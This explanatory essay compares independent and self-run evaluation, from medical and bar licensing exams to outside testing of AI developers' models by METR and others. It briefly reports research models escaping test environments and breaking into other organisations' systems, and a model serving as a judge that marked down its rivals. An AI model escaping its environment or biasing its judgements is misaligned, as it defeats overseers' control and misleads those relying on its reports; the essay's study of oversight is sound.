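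Experts set the original pass mark. Canada's written exam for doctors uses a version of the Nedelsky method, according to *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007). In the basic method, experts cross out the answers to each question that a barely competent doctor would know were wrong. If two answers remain, that doctor has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances. If 60 questions have two answers left and 40 have only one, the pass mark is 60 × 1/2 + 40, or 70 out of 100. For the USMLE, committees review the pass marks in depth every three to four years, according to ECFMG's *Review of USMLE Step 1 Minimum Passing Performance*.

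### The scores from Nepal

Test makers also search candidates' answers for signs of leaks. A candidate who gets 90 per cent of the reused questions right but only 55 per cent of equally hard new ones may well have seen the reused questions before. On 31 January 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal", and said that such patterns can indicate early access to secret questions. It invalidated the scores in doubt. MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that 832 graduates were affected.

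The decision to invalidate a score depended on whether state boards could still rely on it, and was not a finding of cheating. The rules that USMLE (2024) issued for these candidates accept that a person with a doubtful score may have done nothing wrong. Candidates had 15 days to choose a free retest or ask for a review. Those who did not reply, or who failed the retest, faced a three-year suspension.

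The retest was an audit test, and a reasonable way to separate candidates who knew medicine from those who had only known the questions in advance. But it was slow and available at a limited number of centres. NBME scheduled Step 1 for August 2024, Step 2 for September and Step 3 for December.

Staff from the exam's sponsoring organisations first reviewed each disputed score, so the examiners were largely checking their own decision. One graduate, Latika Giri, sued in federal court. In February 2024 Judge Christopher Cooper refused to temporarily restore the scores, citing the "overriding interest in public safety". The ruling placed the burden of the delay on the graduates rather than on future patients, but did not establish that any particular graduate had cheated.

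### Complaints against Canadian doctors

An exam can be secure and fairly marked and still measure nothing useful, and much of the research doesn't rule this out. Several studies reviewed in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* found that students who do well in medical school exams also do well in licensing exams, but that might show only that some people are good at exams.

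Tamblyn and colleagues compared exam scores with later upheld complaints for 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. In the exam, candidates questioned and examined people trained to act as patients, while doctors marked the candidates against checklists. By 2005 the regulators had upheld 696 complaints against the group. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the top quarter. The bottom quarter's rate was still 52 per cent higher after allowing for sex, specialty, province and country of training.

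Some parts of the exams were much better guides than others:

| Part | Change in complaint rate when a score is two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions (written exam) | 51% higher |
| Communication (clinical exam) | 38% higher |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (written exam) | 25% higher |
| Solving problems (clinical exam) | No clear change |
| Taking histories and examining patients (clinical exam) | No clear change |

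The last two scores came from the same clinical exam as the communication score but had no detectable connection with complaints, so independent marking was not enough to make them useful predictors. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the questions on clinical decisions predicted complaints best because their writers focused on points where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes.

The true link with communication is probably stronger than the table shows. The score came from only three or four cases, and its reliability, the share of its variation that isn't random error, was about 0.41. Random error weakens a correlation:

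observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The square root of 0.41 is 0.64, so the observed correlation would be only about two-thirds of the true one.

Even so, the score is weak evidence about any one doctor. Over ten years, the expected number of upheld complaints was 0.43 for a doctor who scored in the bottom quarter and 0.25 for one in the top quarter. The study also provides little evidence about the people an exam keeps out, because they have no patients to complain about them. Only 52 of the doctors had never passed the clinical exam, and they received licences because Canada was still phasing in the requirement.

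### Exam scores and deaths in hospital

In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' scores on the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) with deaths among 150,907 Pennsylvania hospital patients who had conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure. When a doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6 per cent lower, with a plausible range of 1 to 11 per cent. At the sample's death rate, that is about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27. Norcini and colleagues had found almost the same effect in an earlier analysis of the data.

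*Journal Club* (2024), a post on the Sheriff of Sodium's medical education blog, raises several objections to the earlier analysis. Hospital patients see many doctors, so it is doubtful that any one of them deserves the credit or blame for the outcome. High scores also help doctors get into better training programmes, and the training may be what keeps patients alive. NBME researchers did the analysis with funding from exam fees, and they used scores that nobody else can obtain.

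The newer analysis handles differences between hospitals better, but its researchers also worked at the NBME, so the exam's owner is evaluating its own exam. The NBME has less freedom than a school marking its own pupils, because the data on deaths come from a state agency's records. But it still chooses how to analyze them and controls who can repeat the analysis.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors' scores on an outside specialist certification exam with the ratings their own training programmes gave them. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. Patients of highly rated doctors did no better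 than those of low-rated doctors. The comparison allowed for differences between hospitals, so the exam result was not due to better-scoring doctors working in better hospitals.

This is good evidence that an outside exam can reveal something the trainers' ratings miss. It isn't conclusive, because the estimate for the ratings is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of up to about 5 per cent. The exam's advantage was also smaller, at 3.5 per cent, for deaths within 30 days. The exam certifies specialists who already have licences, so the result applies only indirectly to the USMLE.

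### Wisconsin's lawyers

Wisconsin lets graduates of its two law schools practise without taking a bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. Graduates of other schools have to pass one. If the exam keeps out lawyers who would misbehave, the graduates who skipped it should get into trouble more often than those who passed it.

Wisconsin lawyers who skipped the bar exam don't appear to be disciplined more often than those who passed one. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, examined 666 public disciplinary cases from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers who had skipped the exam made up 62.9 per cent of the state's active lawyers and 62.0 per cent of the cases. They had 5.1 cases per 100 lawyers, compared with 5.4 for those who had passed an exam. Without the cases against lawyers who now practise elsewhere, the rates are 4.3 for those who skipped the exam and 4.1 for those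 who passed one. Clients and others also complained about Wisconsin's lawyers at almost exactly the average rate for American states.

A modest effect could still have gone unnoticed. By a rough calculation, the 666 cases are compatible with a discipline rate anywhere from 18 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher among those who skipped the exam than among those who took it. Discipline is also a poor measure of what a bar exam tests, since only 12.9 per cent of the cases involved competence.

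*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) covers four states that in the 1980s began requiring all law graduates to pass the exam. Lawyers who had passed it and lawyers who had not were disciplined at similar rates for a decade. Small differences then appeared, and they grew somewhat after two decades. Markovic reports Rozema's estimate that 5.1 per cent of lawyers would have been sanctioned within 25 years without the change, instead of 3.9 per cent. But all four states introduced an ethics exam at the same time, which may explain the difference. Markovic also finds it odd that a bar exam should take so long to have an effect. This objection is weaker because discipline usually comes late. The average disciplined lawyer in Wisconsin had practised for more than 23 years.

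Wisconsin's schools face outside limits, since they need national accreditation and the state requires each graduate to complete 60 credits in approved areas of law. Their grades may also be fairly accurate. Markovic describes a Connecticut study that had data on lawyers' grades, admissions test scores and bar exam results. Only grades and the rank of the law school independently predicted which lawyers were disciplined.

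Gray and colleagues found the reverse for doctors. The difference may arise because American law schools commonly mark exams anonymously and limit the number of high grades, whereas hospital supervisors rate trainees they work beside every day. If so, a school can adopt some of the safeguards of an outside exam while still marking its own exams. But the grades might become less accurate if they alone decided who could practise.

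### Protecting the profession

Separate examiners can have their own reasons to distort results. Practising lawyers face less competition when fewer newcomers qualify. Markovic's history of the bar exam shows that leading lawyers originally promoted written exams because they feared overcrowding, especially by immigrants and minority groups. Some states ended admission by diploma to keep out Black law students.

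A school may want to pass too many of its own students, so a pass is weak evidence of ability when the school decides who passes. If the profession decides, a fail is weak evidence of incompetence, because its members may want to keep out future competitors. Having experts set the passing standard limits these biases only if the experts ask what a safe practitioner needs to know, not how many practitioners there should be.

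The exam is also expensive for candidates and may not keep many of them out. An Iowa bar committee estimated the total cost between graduation and admission at $29,000. In one large study, about 95 per cent of graduates of accredited law schools eventually passed. Most states allow unlimited attempts, which favours people who can afford to keep trying. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a 34 per cent chance of passing within four attempts, the USMLE's usual limit, and a 65 per cent chance within ten.

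### Step 1 becomes pass or fail

Licensing exams can narrow teaching just as school tests can, especially when people use the scores for another purpose. Hospitals used Step 1 scores to choose among applicants for residency, the training that follows medical school. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* (2025) points out that the exams were never meant to predict success in residency. But even students certain to pass had good reason to study longer for Step 1, because every extra point might help them win a place.

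Since 26 January 2022, candidates have learned only whether they passed Step 1, according to Blueprint Prep's *USMLE Score Reporting*. They no longer gained anything by scoring above the pass mark, but hospitals still had to choose between applicants. Lecturio's *Passing the USMLE Step 2 CK in 2026?*, a guide from a test-preparation company, describes the Step 2 score as now the most important academic filter. Much of the pressure to score well seems to have moved to Step 2, which still has a numerical score.

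### Driving licences in Delhi

Driving tests also separate teaching from certifying, since an instructor teaches and a government examiner tests. In Delhi this separation did not keep unqualified drivers off the road. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007), in *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, followed 822 people who wanted licences. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, a bonus for getting a licence quickly, gave others free driving lessons, and left the rest alone. Later they gave participants their own surprise driving test.

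Both the bonus and the lessons made people more likely to get a licence. But people offered the bonus were also more likely to get one without knowing how to drive. Many applicants paid agents, who could arrange for them to skip the official test. Although the licence came from an examiner with no connection to any driving school, it was poor evidence that its holder could drive. Only the independent retest revealed this, much as repeat measurements exposed the false pollution readings in Gujarat.

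### A university with separate markers

A university can separate teaching from grading internally. In *How outsourcing student assessments can revitalize teaching*, Arnett (2023) suggests that software could mark tests of basic knowledge while expert graders mark longer work, so that parents have less reason to press teachers for higher grades. In an earlier Education Next essay, *Why Teachers Shouldn’t Grade Their Own Students*, Arnett says teachers should still look at samples of pupils' work, as coaches study recordings of competitions. Neither essay gives results from schools that have tried this.

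Western Governors University, an American online university, also has some staff who teach and advise students and others, called evaluators, who only mark their work. This should prevent generous marking that comes from knowing a student. But the university employs both groups and benefits when more students graduate, so it is still grading its own results.

An outside exam is a fairer check on a school's marking than graduation rates or graduates' earnings. Graduation rates can't show whether the marking is accurate, because lenient marking would raise them. Earnings are not much better, since able students may earn more wherever they study. Some subjects already have an outside exam. Newly trained nurses, for example, must pass a national licensing exam whichever university taught them.

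### Skills that change slowly

Secret questions, anonymous marking, identity checks and retests can work however quickly a skill changes, and they do not require the examiner to know how the candidate learned. The Delhi study is the best evidence for retests, and the Canadian results show that the choice of questions matters as much as who marks the answers.

Other parts of the system need time. Equating scores across years works only if the shared questions stay equally hard. Committees can review a pass mark every few years because the knowledge a safe doctor needs changes gradually. Tamblyn and colleagues needed about a decade of complaints to show that exam scores predicted them, and the result was still useful because a doctor who communicated badly in 1995 probably still did in 2005.

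The developer of an AI tutor might replace it several times before a study like that produced results, and the new version might be worse at something the old one did well. Supervised exams for AI systems could keep their questions secret, as licensing exams do, but they would need quicker evidence that a good score means good work. They would also need a stricter identity check, because a school has to know that the version teaching its pupils is the one that passed.

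## Outside evaluation of AI developers' models

The company that builds an AI tutor normally trains the model, chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the scores. The largest AI developers work the same way, though outsiders now do some of the testing, mostly at the developers' invitation.

### One model, two scores

A model's test score can change a great deal with the setup, meaning the software that presents each task, stores the model's notes and turns its replies into actions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result, but that run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

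Both scores are correct. A business that plans to run Astra with the adapted software should probably look at the first, but that score is a poor guide to whether Astra is better than its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Astra is 21 points ahead of that figure on its own setup and 8.7 points behind on the standard one. An adapted setup might raise Fable's score too. A developer that published only its best score would be telling the truth but would mislead many readers about which model was stronger.

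A developer can raise a model's published score by trying several setups and reporting the best result, even if no setup is better than the others. Suppose a model's score varies by chance around 70, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that reports the best of five setups will publish a score of about 73.5 on average. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many setups the developer tried.

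### Who evaluates, and on what terms

Universities, private groups and government bodies such as AISI test models. One of the most prominent private evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

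Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Evaluators learn some facts only if a company volunteers them. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and nobody outside could have discovered or verified it.

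Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. They are outsiders who work inside a company for a long period, with access much like an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees began work in Anthropic's offices in October, using company equipment. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

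Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems right, and it undermines the comparison with banks, which can't revoke their supervisors' authority. But METR can still publish its findings, and an unfavorable report may matter to customers, investors and legislators even if METR can't enforce anything.

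METR's money comes mostly from donors, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. Donations avoid the worst feature of the old system in Gujarat, where the plant paid its auditor, but not every evaluator can raise them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. It suggests the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, as the convener. The fund would keep any one company from paying its own evaluator directly, but if the association also chose the evaluators, the companies as a group would still be hiring their own evaluators.

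### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR conducted the most detailed outside evaluation so far, which examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

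METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

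METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

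The estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but the gap is far too small to detect in data like these, since METR's later figure of 1.9 has a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a reason for caution, but the public wording still understated the acceleration by making an uncertain result look clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

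Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

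METR controlled the analysis and the conclusions, but Anthropic kept a good deal of control over collecting and reporting the evidence. Anthropic had collected the data, could decline requests for more, and decided which evidence the public saw. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

It is hard to guess which way that control would bias the result, because fast progress impresses investors but crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. A second evaluator could resolve some of the doubt by repeating METR's analysis on the same private records and publishing only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

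Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the statement.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have tried to define independence for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum.

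AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist. Its main condition for independence is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any of its shares that the developer's competitors hold. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

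AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from doing other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Companies would give embedded evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, make redactions only to protect a few critical interests, and protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering results. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the letter, which lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the early adopters of AEF-1.

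Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies the AI industry's ties to its evaluators, thinks AEF-1 has many gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) first criticizes the checklist for asking only about simultaneous employment, which misses people who have just left a company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

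Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures, so METR did not hide them. But someone reading a checklist should not have to look elsewhere to learn that an evaluator may soon work for the company. Adding recent and prospective jobs to the question would be easy.

A developer's competitors can also influence its evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 requires disclosure of that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't forbid the arrangement. The risk is that the evaluator will be too harsh, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it served as a judge and marked down its closest rivals. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

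*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces evaluators' funding to billionaires who also invest in AI companies. The billionaires fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about the same pattern if the companies were BP and Shell. That is a fair question about public trust, but the pattern is weaker evidence of bias, because a donor two steps away has less influence over a particular finding than a business has over an auditor it hires. Many of these charities were also set up to reduce the dangers of AI, so their influence might just as easily favour alarming results. Disclosing donors' stakes in AI companies would let readers judge the risk of bias themselves.

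Future access is the hardest problem, because disclosure can't solve it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and AEF-1 can't make a company renew an invitation. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey. Anthropic let METR begin the larger assessment three months later. But this does not oblige Anthropic, or any other company, to keep giving access to evaluators who criticize it.

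People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, which led to the second post. The open letter addresses retaliation and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Those requests are sensible, but the companies have to agree to them.

The standard itself also involves some self-grading, since evaluators wrote the rules for their own independence and METR filled in the checklist for its own assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body for accreditation and funding, which could also check evaluators' claims about themselves.

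### What access can and can't provide

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that embedded evaluation produces useful results. Access alone is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. If a company's agents misbehave in 20 of every 10,000 runs, an evaluator with full access who reads 100 runs chosen at random has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The evaluator would have to read about 1,500 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If the company picks the runs, even 1,500 may reveal nothing. A report that an evaluator had full access and found no problems therefore means little unless it also says how many runs the evaluator read and who selected them.

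According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Even good evidence from outside evaluations can go unused. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports on leading models and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, meaning a changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

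The true rate of inaction is probably lower, because a company may fix a fault quietly or fail to credit the evaluator. Companies might sometimes have good security reasons for this. But when a company doesn't disclose a fix, the evaluator has to test again and the public can't tell whether the fault remains. Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, honest reports led the dirtiest plants to cut pollution because they expected punishment. A developer that expects no consequences has less reason to act on an honest evaluation.

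### A proctored exam for models

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes to examine models in much the same way as people who take university admission tests. Its system, PeerBench, has three main protections:

- Models take the tests in a sealed environment, under supervision.
- Questions come from a secret bank that the organisers keep renewing.
- Old questions become public after they retire, so that outsiders can check them.

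A community of contributors would govern the system, so the developer would not choose the questions. Delayed publication is the cleverest part, because it keeps current questions secret and the public has to trust the examiner only until publication. Anyone could then look for bad questions or wrong marks.

Exam questions are hard to keep secret from developers because the leading commercial models usually run on their makers' computers, where the maker can record every question. Suppose the organisers hold a bank of 1,000 questions and draw 100 at random for each exam. After one exam a developer has seen 10 per cent of the bank, and after ten it has seen about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The organisers would have to keep paying for good new questions, replacing them about as fast as they used them. They could avoid this by running the model on a computer that the developer can't observe, but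 the developer would then have to trust somebody else with the model, its most valuable property.

Contributors may have conflicts of interest. One who works for a developer could write questions that suit its models, and friendly reviewers could approve them. The contributor could also warn colleagues what to expect. The organisers would also have to make scores comparable from one exam to the next, as licensing bodies do. And an exam measures only what a model can do in the exam, whereas answering METR's question about the speed of research at Anthropic required interviews and company records.

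### The developers' case

Developers argue that their own teams should do most of the evaluation. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties confirm or supplement the results where appropriate. Internal teams know how a model was trained and where it tends to fail, and they can test it months before release. An outsider who has a week with a public version of the model will miss things that an internal team would catch.

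Developers know their own models best, which is a good reason for them to keep testing and to let outsiders talk to the people who ran the tests, as METR did. Anthropic's researchers explained what their figures meant, and METR decided what to conclude from them. But a company's knowledge of its model doesn't make it the right party to decide whether "roughly two" or "less than two" appears in the public report.

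METR's assessment took several people about 27 person-weeks in total, which is little compared with what it takes to develop a leading model. Evaluators could do many more such studies if enough people had the training, but skilled outsiders are scarce. Until more people are trained, evaluators will have to choose the most important claims to check.

Developers have some grounds for keeping their training secrets out of an evaluator's files, because leaks are a real danger. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

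Developers and evaluators both have information they need to keep from each other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a held-out test is of little use once the developer has seen it. Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment protects the developer's data but may expose the evaluators' questions. Confidentiality can justify limits on where evaluators work and what they publish, but it doesn't require the developer to choose the evaluators or grade itself.

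### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to appoint independent experts to do so. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules that would give these evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to whatever the developer's employees can reach. These evaluators work for the public, and the developer can't replace them with more lenient ones.

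The EU also has a Code of Practice for developers, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify what that means in practice.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is much closer to bank supervision than METR's present arrangement is.

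The main arrangements differ most in who can dismiss the evaluator:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks | Gain from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | Outsiders, if they can rerun the tests | Reputation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Readers, without most of the key evidence | Reputation, at some risk to future access |
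| European Commission | The Commission | The public | The courts, if a company challenges a fine | No client to lose |

METR is in a much better position than an auditor in Gujarat's old system, since its income doesn't depend on Anthropic's approval. It still needs that approval for access, without which it could not have compared the public and private versions of the August report.

A public evaluator can keep its access without pleasing the company, but it may want to please its government, which might not welcome a bad result if it hopes its own country's developers will win or uses their models itself. The Forum's letter asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would help with government evaluators too, because an evaluator is less likely to soften a finding that another may report in full.
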